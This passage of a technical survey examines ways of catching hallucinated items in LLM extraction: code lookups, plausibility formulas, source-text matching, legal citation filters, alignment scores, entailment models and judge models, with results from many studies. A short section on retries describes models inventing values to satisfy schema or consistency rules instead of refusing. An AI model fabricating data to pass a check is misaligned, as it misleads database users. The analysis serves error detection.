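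Part of the check does not need the catalogue. A SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit that a program can calculate from the other digits, and in most of the tests more than 99% of the malformed codes had an incorrect check digit. Withdrawn codes, roughly 4% to 5% of the distinct codes the models returned, have correct check digits, so the program has to look up whether a code is still active.

How many errors an existence check catches depends heavily on the task. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, had GPT-5 assign German procedure codes to 100 reports of brain tumour operations. Their averages imply 172 hallucinated codes across five versions of the task, including 78 that an existence check would have missed because they were real codes that did not fit the operation.

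Attaching the official catalogue to the prompt cut the hallucinated codes from 105 to 51, but the number of fully correct reports stayed at 44. Attaching rules on when to use the most common codes raised it to 79, with eight hallucinated codes. (The paper also counts 66 wrongly coded reports both with and without the catalogue, which cannot be right if 44 of 100 were correct.)

An existence check would have caught even less in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, where models chose codes for studies of how drugs are used. Only five of the 96 wrong codes were malformed or non-existent. Another 62 came from a different coding system than the reference, and the models omitted 268 codes.

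*Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes its coding of diagnoses as "zero-hallucination" in its full title, but its proof covers only codes that do not exist. The paper also counts a valid code for a condition the patient does not have as a hallucination, and says that no automated system fully eliminates this second type.

### Repairing codes, and rejecting genuine references

A pipeline can also search the catalogue for likely codes and have the model choose one. When Born and colleagues gave the models five candidates for each phrase the models had found, the share of non-existent codes fell from 10.9–17.8% to almost zero. The effect on quality is unclear, because the F1 score fell from 44–61% to 19–23%, while a score based on how far the coded text overlapped with the reference rose from 5–9% to 12–15%. The researchers did not tune the search, and the five candidates may often have lacked the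 right code.

A model choosing from candidate codes may also return one when it should return none. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, most of the 33 models almost never invented a code when they had search results to choose from, but in some examples models selected a code even for unintelligible input.

*Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* describes a repair step that runs after extraction. The step retrieves ten candidates for each item, and a small model picks the replacement code. If no candidate reaches a similarity of 0.9, the program keeps the original code to avoid adding new errors, so an invented code can remain.

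Lookup can also reject genuine items, as it did with citations in an audit of 50 survey papers. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrects the audit's original finding that 17.0% of the citations matched no publication. Of the 939 citations reported as unmatched, 652 lead to the cited work, and İlter traced none to a fabricated reference. The audit's program had read the citations from PDFs, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the surrounding text.

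The new audit used the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012. The initial automatic lookup flagged only five of them, along with 44 other references. Two of the fabricated references had a real paper's correct identifier but a false author list, so resolving the identifier made them look genuine.

### Units, ranges and totals

Plausibility rules compare numbers with physical limits or with each other. Fang, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers*, extracted the structure of lasers built from hundreds of very thin layers. One output gave thicknesses of 0.38 and 1.3 instead of 3.8 and 13.0, probably because the model confused nanometres with ångströms, which are ten times smaller. The program tests whether each number is within a permitted range and whether the lists of materials, thicknesses and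 doping levels have the same length. If a field fails, the program returns it to the model with the expected unit or range. A range check could still miss the value of 1.3, because 1.3 nanometres is a realistic thickness.

PERLA converts all values to standard units and then uses a formula that links four of them:

efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor / 100

Here current density is in milliamperes per square centimetre, voltage is in volts, and the fill factor is the percentage of current times voltage that the cell can deliver as power. For 25 mA/cm², 1.15 V and 80%, the efficiency is 23.0%. If the model took 1.05 V from another cell in the same paper, the formula would give 21.0%. The program discards any cell whose calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points.

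To measure accuracy, Shabih and colleagues compared the model's output with a reference for 101 cells from 20 papers. These are some of the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Field | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 95.0% | 88.5% |
| Current density | 95.8% | 51.1% |
| Voltage | 94.4% | 50.8% |
| Fill factor | 93.0% | 77.6% |
| Band gap of the material | 77.3% | 48.7% |
| Duration of a manufacturing step | 79.3% | 23.4% |

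The researchers measured these scores before the number checks, so the table does not show how much the checks help. They expect the finished database to be more accurate. Precision also covers only fields with a value in both the reference and the output, so a value invented for a field that should be blank apparently does not lower precision. The formula checks the four fields that were already the most accurate of these six. It also needs all four values, and the model found only about half of the voltages and current densities.

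After the checks, 99.6% of the automatically extracted cells satisfied the formula, compared with 82.2% of those in the older database. The pipeline deletes cells that fail, so the higher figure is not independent evidence of accuracy. Not all the failures in the older database are mistakes, because some papers report averages over several cells, and the product of three averages generally differs from the average efficiency. The check can therefore delete numbers that the model copied correctly.

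### A penicillin allergy with the right form

The penicillin allergy in the metformin record passes the format check. It would also pass a vocabulary check, because SNOMED CT has a code for penicillin allergy, and a plausibility check, because the allergy is so common that no sensible rule would exclude it.

A rule can favour a hallucinated item. A program that requires a matching diagnosis for every drug would accept the record that lists metformin with a hallucinated diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and reject a correct record that lists metformin without a diagnosis. If the program then reported the missing diagnosis and prompted the model again, the model could satisfy the rule by adding diabetes.

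### When a retry replaces an error with an invention

Retrying until a record passes can favour inventions over refusals. In Usman's test with required fields and no escape value, a schema check would reject Haiku 4.5's refusals and accept GPT-5.5's inventions. It would also reject Opus 4.8's responses to some support tickets, which were readable JSON in a format of the model's own, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason.

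Usman did not test retries, but the counts for the posts without replies allow a rough estimate of their effect on Opus, which broke the format in 39 of 53 trials. If every retry were like an independent first attempt, the chance of four broken records in a row would be (39/53)⁴, or about 29%, and the other 71% of requests would end with a valid record. Half of Opus's valid records contained fabrications, so the fabrication rate would rise from 13% to about 35%. Error messages about missing fields could push the rate higher. A model that refuses as consistently as Haiku might keep refusing.

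Verma's retry loop eventually produced valid output for 451 of Haiku's 475 rejected first replies, but the study checked only the format, so it cannot show whether the retries introduced false values. None of these studies measured how often a retry replaces a refusal with a fabrication.

The risk probably depends on the type of error. A model can correct a confused unit by rereading the source, but rereading can't supply a fact that the source lacks. PERLA retries only when the output does not fit the data model, and it discards cells that fail the formula. If it returned those cells to the language model instead, the language model could calculate a missing or inconsistent value from the other three. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists storing an explicit "unknown" as an alternative to another retry, but the schema must include such an escape value.

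## Checking whether an item appears in the source text

A program that searches the metformin note for "penicillin" finds nothing, so it can delete the allergy that passed every format check. Searching the source works best for items the model should have copied, such as drug names, quotations and citations. It helps little with fields where the model picks a category. For example, a note that supports the label "absent" for chest pain doesn't normally contain the word "absent".

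The program also needs a rule for when an item matches the source text. A strict rule deletes correct items that differ from the source only by a capital letter or a line break, while a loose one keeps invented items that resemble something in the source.

### Exact and normalised matching

An exact match requires the item to occur in the source character for character. "Metformin 500 mg" would fail because the note has a lower-case "m". Most programs therefore normalise both texts first by removing differences that don't affect the meaning. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026), which scores extracted product details against reference answers, converts text to lower case and strips the surrounding spaces. A program can also delete all spaces and punctuation, so that "500mg" matches "500 mg" even if a line break separates the number from the unit.

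Short items can falsely match parts of longer words. For example, a plain search for "als", the normalised name of a disease of the motor nerves, finds it inside "also". A program can prevent this by accepting only whole words, but not if normalisation has deleted the spaces.

Even after normalisation, a search deletes correct items that the model has reworded or calculated. A dose of "0.5 g" and a daily total of "1,000 mg" are correct for the metformin note, but neither appears in it. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), a model lists what each add-on for an AI agent can do and must quote the add-on's text for each claim. The search for these quotations rejected 5.7% of the claims, including some that were apparently true but misquoted, so the figure is not a hallucination rate.

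When a program can't find an item in the source text, it can downgrade the item instead of deleting it. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that looks for earlier papers that undermine a new paper's claim to novelty. If the system can't find the quotation used as evidence against the claim, it changes its verdict to "cannot refute". A program can also record where it finds an item. Google's *Introducing LangExtract* presents a free extraction library that stores each entity's exact position in the source, so a reviewer can go straight to it.

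### Edit distance

Scanned documents contain misread letters, and models make small copying errors. To allow for both, a program can measure how different two strings are. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a competition to detect hallucinations, converts the distance to a similarity:

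similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

*Beyond Exact Match* treats strings as matching if their similarity is at least 90%. A whole document is much longer than any item, so a program has to compare the item with every stretch of the document that is as long as the item and take the best score. With this method, the paper gives "Fiji" a score of 100% against "Fiji Natural Artesian Water".

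A one-character difference can reflect a scanning error or a different fact. The first two rows of the table come from *Problem Solved?* (2025), a study of extraction from forms. The climate models in the last row come from *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, and the dose is an invented example.

| Extracted | Correct text | Edits | Similarity | Same fact? |
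|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Slatters | Jim Slattery | 1 | 92% | Yes, with a misread letter |
| 1992-04-24 | 1992-04-21 | 1 | 90% | No |
| metformin 50 mg | metformin 500 mg | 1 | 94% | No |
| ACCESS-ESM1 | ACCESS-ESM1.5 | 2 | 85% | No |

No similarity threshold accepts the misread name and also rejects the wrong dose. Comparing each item with only the best-matching stretch of the source text makes the last row worse, because "ACCESS-ESM1" is part of the longer name and scores 100%. The climate researchers therefore use string matching rules for model names instead of a general measure of similarity. Numbers, dates and codes also need rules like these.

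*Problem Solved?* reports only one mistake by approximate matching in 1,730 extractions. But the researchers counted a match as a mistake only when the model had picked a wrong value although the right one was available. They accepted matches with invented values, such as the date in the table, so the result is weak evidence of how well approximate matching catches hallucinations.

The right tolerance also depends on the length of the item and the quality of the text. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) allows about one wrong character in five because the books are scanned. A looser limit sometimes raised scores further, but the researchers decided against it because it could hide real errors. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) counts edits in tokens and allows up to 15% of the passage's length, with a maximum of ten. A five-token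 passage must therefore match exactly, but a 20-token passage can differ by three tokens, so it can still match when the word "not" is missing.

### Standard identifiers

Edit distance doesn't help when the item and the source use different names for the same thing. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" have few letters in common, but they have the same SNOMED CT code. A program can assign codes to the item and to every term in the source, then keep the item if its code is among those from the source. This test is stricter than looking the code up in the catalogue, but it depends on assigning the right codes to both the item and the source terms.

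The methods can be combined in a short algorithm:

```
for each item in the record:
    if normalise(item) occurs in normalise(source):
        keep
    else if identifier(item) is in identifiers(source):
        keep
    else if item has no digits and best_similarity(item, source) >= 90%:
        keep
    else:
        delete
```

For the five items in the metformin record, the algorithm gives these results:

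| Item | Found in the note? | Result | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin 500 mg | Yes | Keep | Yes |
| Type 2 diabetes | No | Delete | Yes |
| Chest pain | Yes, after "denies" | Keep | No |
| Stroke | Yes, after "Father had a" | Keep | No |
| Penicillin allergy | No | Delete | Yes |

A stricter threshold would not catch the chest pain or the stroke, because both terms match the note exactly and the program does not check the words around them.

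### A filter for legal citations

Citations suit this kind of check because a judgment either cites a given law or doesn't. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) built a filter for citations in Italian tax court judgments. They used DeepSeek V3 to divide 328,605 judgments into the legal questions each one decides. For each question, the model wrote a record with the facts, the legal references, the judge's reasoning and a summary. This cost about a third of a US cent per judgment.

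The filter checks references to laws, court decisions and administrative guidance in three steps, and keeps a reference as soon as it passes one of them:

1. **Text match.** The program converts the reference and the judgment to lower case, deletes everything except letters and digits, and searches for the reference.
2. **Legal identifiers.** Linkoln, a parser for Italian legal citations, converts the reference and all citations in the judgment to standard identifiers where it can. These include ECLI for court decisions and CELEX for European Union law. The program looks for the reference's identifier among those from the judgment.
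3. **Number and year.** The program searches the judgment for the reference's number, and then for its year within 100 characters on either side. This finds citations whose wording or abbreviations differ.

Legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or identifier. The model also tended to list ordinary legal concepts, like fiscal residence, as principles. Two experts in tax law therefore compiled a list of 182 permitted principles, with variant wordings, from the extracted records, excluding those from the 50 judgments reserved for testing. The filter keeps a principle only if it is on the list and its text also appears in the judgment.

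Each extra step for ordinary citations saves some correct ones but also gives invented ones another chance to pass. Principles, however, must pass both tests, so invented ones are more likely to be removed, but so are correct ones.

### How much the filter removed

The same two experts checked the citations from the 50 test judgments:

| | Deleted | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 29 | 2 | 31 |
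| Valid | 7 | 226 | 233 |
| Total | 36 | 228 | 264 |

The hallucination rate fell from 11.7% (with a 95% interval of 6.6% to 17.8%) to 0.9% (0.0% to 2.3%). Validator recall was 93.5%, and valid loss was 3.0% (1.1% to 5.3%). These figures agree with the formula for the residual rate:

h' = (0.1174 × 0.0645) / (0.1174 × 0.0645 + 0.8826 × 0.9700) = 0.9%

Filtering reduced hallucinated citations from one for every 7.5 valid ones to one for every 113, a fifteenfold improvement.

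Piccioli and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole judgments. The interval for the residual rate starts at zero because some resamples contain neither of the surviving hallucinations. A Wilson interval, which treats the citations as independent, runs from 0.2% to 3.1%. With either interval, the improvement is much too large to be due to chance, although the exact residual rate is uncertain.

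The rate of invented citations before filtering may also vary between runs. When the researchers repeated the extraction with identical settings, the two runs' citations agreed with an F1 score of 73.2%, compared with 97.1% between the two experts. They made this comparison before filtering, so some of the disagreement comes from invented citations that the filter would have deleted.

### Two invented court decisions

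Both remaining hallucinations are court decisions. Each has a number and year that appear together in the judgment, but the court is wrong. They passed the third step because it does not check the court.

The 100-character window allows another kind of error. One record lists three decisions of Italy's highest court in a row: 26689/2022, 7440/2021 and 15570/2023. If a judgment cites them in this form, an invented decision 7440/2022 would pass, because "2022" appears within 100 characters of "7440". The third step could also accept the wrong article of a real law, since the number and year identify only the law. The experts found no surviving errors of this type.

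According to Piccioli and colleagues, references with the right number and year but the wrong authority are very rare. They are rare among all citations, but they account for two of the 11 hallucinated citations that were not principles. A program could catch some of them by also comparing the court whenever the parser recognises it in both texts.

The filter also fails to remove an invented court decision if the model groups it with a real one. The prompt tells the model to put consecutive decisions into a single item, and the filter deletes an item only if it classifies every reference in it as hallucinated.

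### Principles and the definition of a hallucination

Principles make up only 29 of the 264 citations but 20 of the 31 hallucinations. Their hallucination rate is 69%, compared with 4.7% (11 of 235) for all other citations. The filter deleted all 20 hallucinated principles, so it caught nine of the other 11 hallucinations. Its recall for non-principle citations is therefore 82%, and it reduced their hallucination rate from 4.7% to about 0.9%.

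Of the 20 hallucinated principles, eight are real legal principles that the judgment does not cite. The other 12 do appear in the judgment but are not principles. If a hallucination is an item that the source does not support, these 12 qualify, because the judgment does not present them as principles. If a hallucination has to be absent from the text, they don't, and the initial rate is 7.2%:

| | Experts' definition | Absent from the text |
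|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated before filtering | 31 of 264 (11.7%) | 19 of 264 (7.2%) |
| Hallucinated citations caught | 29 of 31 (93.5%) | 17 of 19 (89.5%) |
| Other citations deleted | 7 of 233 (3.0%) | 19 of 245 (7.8%) |
| Hallucinated after filtering | 2 of 228 (0.9%) | 2 of 228 (0.9%) |

The residual rate is the same under both definitions, but the filter looks less precise under the stricter one, because deleting the 12 concepts then counts as a loss.

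The result for principles may also somewhat overstate how well the filter works. The experts who wrote the list of permitted principles also decided which of the model's principles were genuine, so the filter and the reference both reflect the same people's judgement. Other lawyers might judge some principles differently.

### Errors outside the filter's reach

A citation that appears in the judgment can still be wrong for the record. The model has to list the references that the judge used to decide a particular question, but judgments also report the laws and precedents that the parties relied on. The filter searches the whole judgment, so it accepts these too. About a quarter of the citations that passed the filter were not on the experts' lists of relevant references, although most of them appear in the text.

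The experts agreed almost perfectly on relevance, which suggests that this is more than a matter of taste. Listing a precedent as a basis for the decision when only the taxpayer cited it is the same kind of error as recording the father's stroke as the patient's. If all irrelevant citations counted as hallucinated, the residual rate would be about 26% instead of 0.9%.

The filter checks only the legal references. The model also explained why the judge cited some of the references, and the experts judged 80.8% of these explanations faithful. The unfaithful explanations stay in the database even when the citation is genuine. The experts also rejected four of the 78 legal questions the model extracted, and the researchers excluded those four from the citation results.

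The summaries scored an average of 4.74 out of 5 for containing only information from the judgment. This average is good, but it doesn't show how many summaries contain invented information. In one published record, about a snail farmer who bought a tractor, the summary mentions Article 30 of the decree on value-added tax, but the list of references includes only Articles 4 and 5 of that decree. The judgment may well cite Article 30, but the filter would not detect the error if it didn't.

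For a plain list of citations, a language model may not be necessary. Linkoln can extract citations directly from a judgment and, like any tagger, cannot invent them. Piccioli and colleagues compared the two methods on 31 judgments, using Linkoln only on the section with the judge's reasoning. The ranges cover the two experts, who annotated different but overlapping sets of judgments:

| Method | Relevant citations found | Share of output that is relevant |
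|---|---|---|
| Linkoln alone | 88–96% | 54–81% |
| DeepSeek V3 with the filter | 77–78% | 75–88% |

Linkoln finds more of the relevant citations but also more irrelevant ones. It can't link a citation to the legal question it helps to decide. The program found the heading of the reasoning section in only 39 of the 50 test judgments.

### Choosing a similarity threshold

The best way to choose a threshold is to try several on items that people have checked. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* for references that models wrote from memory. Their program looked up each reference in CrossRef, a registry of publications, and accepted it if a registered title was similar enough. Although the program searched a registry rather than a source text, choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off.

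The researchers checked 115 references by hand. Their published scores imply that 34 were valid and 81 were hallucinated, which makes it possible to calculate the residual rate at each threshold:

| Similarity required | Hallucinated references accepted | Valid references rejected | Residual hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 1 | 42% |
| 90% | 8 | 3 | 21% |
| 95% | 5 or 6 | 6 | 15–18% |

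Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% removes 16 more hallucinated references and loses two more valid ones. Raising it again to 95% removes only two or three more hallucinated references and loses another three valid ones, often because of a missing subtitle or a formatting difference. Abu Ahmad and colleagues chose 90% and recommend testing the threshold again before using it elsewhere. A threshold of 95% might be justified for a database where false references are unacceptable, but about one in six of the accepted references would still be hallucinated, because so many were hallucinated to begin with.

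### How the threshold changes the measured rate

When researchers use a similarity search to measure hallucinations, the threshold partly determines the result. The climate project in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* shows this for the evidence passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro returned with its triples. The rates are the share of passages with no close match in the paper:

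| Similarity required | Hallucinated, all passages | Hallucinated, without tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.14% | 0.63% |
| 75% | 6.79% | 1.04% |
| 80% | 7.74% | 1.44% |

Without tables and figures, raising the similarity threshold from 70% to 80% more than doubles the hallucination rate, even though Gemini's output is unchanged. The rates that Sternfeld and colleagues measured were even more sensitive to the permitted difference. A hallucination rate from a similarity search is therefore hard to interpret unless the threshold is reported with it.

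Tables and figures have a larger effect than the threshold. Gemini read the PDF files directly, while the matching program searched text extracted by a separate parser, and the two rendered tables and figures differently. This difference probably explains many of the apparent hallucinations. But the lower rates do not show that Gemini read the tables and figures correctly, and these often contain the numbers that database users need.

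The same kind of search, used as a validator, deleted 1,578 of the project's 39,964 triples (3.9%). This is below every rate in the table that includes tables and figures. The paper does not specify which triples the table covers, so the 3.9% is hard to reconcile with those rates.

The search removed few of the wrong triples. In the full pipeline, it ran after a check of the permitted types and relations, and deleted 1,014 of the remaining 28,914 triples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge model, rated 835 of the deleted triples as correct. According to its ratings, the search removed only 11% of the wrong triples (179 of about 1,650) and 3.1% of the correct ones, almost the same share of correct triples as the Italian filter removed.

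The Italian filter searches for the citation itself, so an invented citation usually has no match. The climate project's program instead searches for the evidence passage, which it found in the paper for nearly nine in ten of the wrong triples.

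## Checking whether the cited passage supports the item

A quotation can be genuine and still not support its item. For example, "Patient denies chest pain" does not support the chest pain item in the metformin record. After finding a passage in the source, a validator must therefore also compare it with the item. A small model trained for this task or a judge model can make the comparison, but both miss some hallucinated items and flag some correct ones.

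### Genuine quotations behind invalid records

In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun (2026) had four language models search 15,600 annual reports of US companies for economic shocks, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Each record needed a verbatim quotation, and a program rejected output whose quotations it could not match to the report. Two judge models from different developers then audited a sample of the records on current and past shocks. Based on their ratings, only an estimated 25% to 44% were fully valid.

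The prompt asked for events that the report says have affected the company. A sentence from the report warning that a recession could reduce sales would pass the quotation check without meeting that condition. Gun did not compare the judges with human readers, so the exact share of unsupported records is uncertain. But the quotation check would look sufficient only if the judges were wrong about most of the records they rejected.

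### Turning an item into a hypothesis

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is called neutral. To validate an item, a program uses the evidence passage as the premise and turns the item into a hypothesis. It keeps the item only if the model finds entailment. For the metformin record, a perfect model would give these results:

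| Evidence passage | Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Started metformin 500 mg twice daily | The patient takes metformin 500 mg | Entailment |
| Started metformin 500 mg twice daily | The patient has type 2 diabetes | Neutral |
| Patient denies chest pain | The patient has chest pain | Contradiction |
| Father had a stroke | The patient has had a stroke | Neutral |
| None | The patient is allergic to penicillin | Nothing to test |

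The hypothesis has to include everything the field implies. "Condition: stroke" does not mention the patient, so a model could reasonably accept "Father had a stroke" as support.

Each hypothesis should also contain only one fact. Suppose a record lists metformin 500 mg three times daily, and the drug and dose are right but the frequency is wrong. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) recommends splitting text into single claims because correct content around an error can hide it. Its prompt has the model copy each claim word for word, since a model that paraphrases may silently correct the error.

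### How SafePassage finds the evidence

Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *SafePassage*, combine a search for the passage with a test of support. They define a safe passage as a snippet that the model copies from the document, that exists there and that supports the extracted item. Their pipeline has three steps:

1. **Extraction.** The model returns each item together with a passage copied from the document.
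2. **Alignment.** A program looks for the passage in the document and rejects the item if it finds no good match.
3. **Scoring.** An entailment model or a judge model decides whether the matching text supports the item.

The researchers tested it on Canadian refugee decisions. Nine models extracted dates, places, organisations, judges' names and the type of hearing.

The second step uses the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which dates from 1981 and comes from molecular biology. It awards points for matching characters, deducts points for mismatches and gaps, and finds the pair of stretches with the highest total. This is called local alignment, because either text can have unmatched material before and after the aligned stretch. The alignment score is

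s = M / L

where L is the length of the aligned stretch and M is the number of matching characters in it. In the paper's example, 31 of 35 characters match, which gives 0.886. The program keeps an item if the score is at least 0.6.

The threshold is low because models copy imperfectly. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model tested, changed the text for about 5% of its items, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout for 42%. The models corrected scanning errors and capitalization, skipped words, and occasionally translated text. In one bilingual document, "hearing l'audience june 19, 2013" became "hearing june 19, 2013". Only 21 of the 32 aligned characters (66%) match, so a threshold of 90% would have rejected the item even though its date is correct.

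After alignment, the scorer receives the document's own wording instead of the model's copy. This is safer than judging the copy, because an inexact quotation and its closest match can differ in meaning. Gun describes a related study in which a program replaced inexact quotations from company reports with similar source text. Two readers checked 100 replacements and agreed that 74 kept the meaning and seven changed it. They disagreed or were unsure about the rest.

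### A short match with a perfect score

Dividing by the aligned length has a weakness, which the following example illustrates. It is an analysis of the formula and not a result from the paper. Suppose a model supports the penicillin allergy with the invented passage "Patient is allergic to penicillin." The metformin note begins "Patient denies chest pain." If each match earns one point and each mismatch or gap costs one, the best local alignment is just the word "Patient" and the space after it:

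| Divide the 8 matching characters by | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned length (8) | 1.00 | Keep |
| Length of the model's passage (34) | 0.24 | Reject |

The invented passage gets a perfect score because the alignment ignores everything after the first word. The paper does not list its penalties for mismatches and gaps, so its program may behave differently. Dividing by the length of the model's passage would prevent this perfect score and would also help with the bilingual date, where all 21 characters of the copy occur in the document.

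In the full pipeline, the scorer should still catch the error, because it would receive only the word "Patient" as evidence of a penicillin allergy. A system that used only the alignment score would keep the item.

The extraction prompt may cause more problems than the formula because it asks for a minimal passage, just the entity and one or two neighbouring words. For the father's stroke, this could be "had a stroke". The passage would align perfectly, but the scorer could not determine from it who had the stroke.

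### Small models and judge models as scorers

Barrow and colleagues compared six scorers on items that people had labelled. Precision here is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, an off-the-shelf entailment model | 0.319 | 0.210 |
| HHEM 2.1, an off-the-shelf hallucination detector | 0.800 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge model | 0.878 | 0.782 |
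| DeBERTaV3 tuned on synthetic labels | 0.937 | 0.705 |
| DeBERTaV3 tuned on 500 human labels | 0.950 | 0.724 |
| DeBERTaV3 tuned on both | 0.928 | 0.857 |

The synthetic labels were about 40,000 verdicts from the GPT-4.1 judge. With these as a starting point, 200 human labels were enough for the small model to outperform GPT-4.1. The human labels took about two hours to collect.

Without tuning, the entailment model missed about four in five hallucinated items, and two-thirds of its flags were wrong. This may be partly because the hypotheses looked like "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17", while entailment models are mostly trained on ordinary sentences. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) used a larger version of DeBERTaV3 to check claims about people's emotions. The model agreed with human labels on 84% of 56 pairs of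 claims and evidence, the same as a judge model. The sample is small, but the result suggests that off-the-shelf entailment models do not always perform as poorly as they did on the refugee decisions.

The tuned model's lead over GPT-4.1 is also less certain than it looks in the table. The scores are consistent with a test set of 105 hallucinated items, of which the tuned model caught 90 and GPT-4.1 would have caught about 82. A difference of eight items could be partly due to chance. The tuned model was also trained on the same types of fields it was tested on. It would need new labels for a new schema, whereas a judge model can start with a new prompt.

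The small model's clearer advantage is its lower cost. Barrow and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 costs about 2,000 times as much per item, although their rounded prices give a ratio closer to 2,900. At those prices, checking a million items would cost about $2,000 with GPT-4.1 and less than $1 with the small model.

### What the 85% reduction measures

The paper's abstract reports that the pipeline reduces hallucinations by up to 85%. This figure is the best scorer's recall on the labelled items, 0.857. Deleting every item the scorer flagged would remove that share of the hallucinated ones, but the researchers did not measure a dataset's hallucination rate before and after running the pipeline.

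The published scores allow a rough estimate of the scorer's effect. People labelled 1,500 items, and the researchers used up to 500 of them for training. If the other 1,000 were the test set, 105 of them were hallucinated, and the scorer flagged 90 of those and seven correct items. Removing every flagged item would reduce the hallucination rate from 10.5% to 1.7% and lose 0.8% of the correct items.

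These figures depend on what counts as hallucinated. The annotators judged each item against its passage, not the whole document. One of the paper's examples of bad grounding is the location "Canada" with the passage "refugee protection division". The passage does not mention Canada, but a Canadian refugee decision almost certainly does elsewhere. Deleting such an item removes a correct fact because the model copied the wrong passage. The valid loss is therefore probably higher than 0.8% when measured against whole documents.

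The same scores can rank the models that extract the items. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same developer. For example, GPT-4.1 ranked above GPT-4.1-mini, followed by GPT-4.1-nano. The best was o4-mini, the only reasoning model. The documents supported about 95% of its items, which at nine items per document leaves about one unsupported item in every two documents. Llama 4 Scout did surprisingly badly. The ranking doesn't account for items the models missed, and newer models may rank differently, since all nine tested are from 2025 or earlier.

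### Judges that read the whole document

A judge model can read the entire source instead of one passage. This helps when the evidence is spread over several places or when the extractor has cited the wrong passage. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to extract experiments from 561 papers for a database on the chemical recycling of PET plastic. A program had divided each paper into numbered blocks of text. The model cited the blocks that supported each record, so it didn't have to copy passages and risk miscopying them. Requiring these citations also raised the extraction's F1 score from about 0.72 to 0.78.

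The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, compared each record with the full paper. Many papers report a series of experiments with the same catalyst but different temperatures or times, and the extractor sometimes combined values from two of them. Each value in such a record appears in the paper, so a text search would find them all. The judge therefore had to check whether the values came from the same experiment.

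The judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers for 85.7% of 112 records. The reviewers included every record on which the judge and a simpler automatic check disagreed, so the sample probably contained more difficult cases than usual. In the full database, the judge accepted 67.5% of 3,942 records as written. The other 32.5% is not a hallucination rate, because a record has many fields and some of the judge's objections will be wrong.

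*Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) gave a second model the document and the values a first model had extracted. The second model's corrected values matched the reference 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the original values. The paper suggests that checking a proposed value is easier than finding one.

### How often a judge is wrong

A validation pipeline usually treats a judge's flags as errors without checking them. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited every claim their judge rejected on its first pass. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then split the answers into individual claims and, as the judge, compared each one with five passages retrieved from European treatment guidelines. The researchers used four retrieval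 methods and ran each three times, so the judge often flagged the same claim more than once.

| Finding of the audit | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 284 | 59 |
| Error by the judge | 235 | 75 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 18 |
| Based on a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 8 |
| Total | 606 | 160 |

Only 47% of the flags were hallucinations by the study's definition. Among distinct claims, the judge's errors outnumbered the hallucinations. In extraction, however, the last two kinds of claim would also count as hallucinated items, because the source does not support them. By that standard, 61% of the flags were correct.

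To estimate how many wrong claims the judge had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the verdicts. Based on this review, an estimated 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims, or about 450, were wrong (95% interval 95 to 963). If all of these claims come from the first pass, about 5% of all claims were hallucinated, and the judge caught roughly 39% of them. The judge wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the correct claims, but because there were about 19 correct claims for every hallucinated one, it produced almost as many false flags as true ones.

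In extraction, too, when few items are hallucinated, a large share of a validator's flags will be wrong unless its valid loss is extremely low. Deleting the flagged claims in this study would have lowered the hallucination rate only from about 5% to 3.2%.

Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the flagged claims instead, and report genuine errors in 1.7% of the final answers. But this figure covers only claims that the judge still rejected at the end, so it omits the estimated 450 wrong claims that the judge had accepted, nearly one for every four answers.

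Rewriting also created errors. Of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers, 17 came from the corrections. In some cases, the judge had rejected a correct claim and GPT-5.4 replaced it with a false one. Deleting a correct item removes a fact from the database but does not add a false one.

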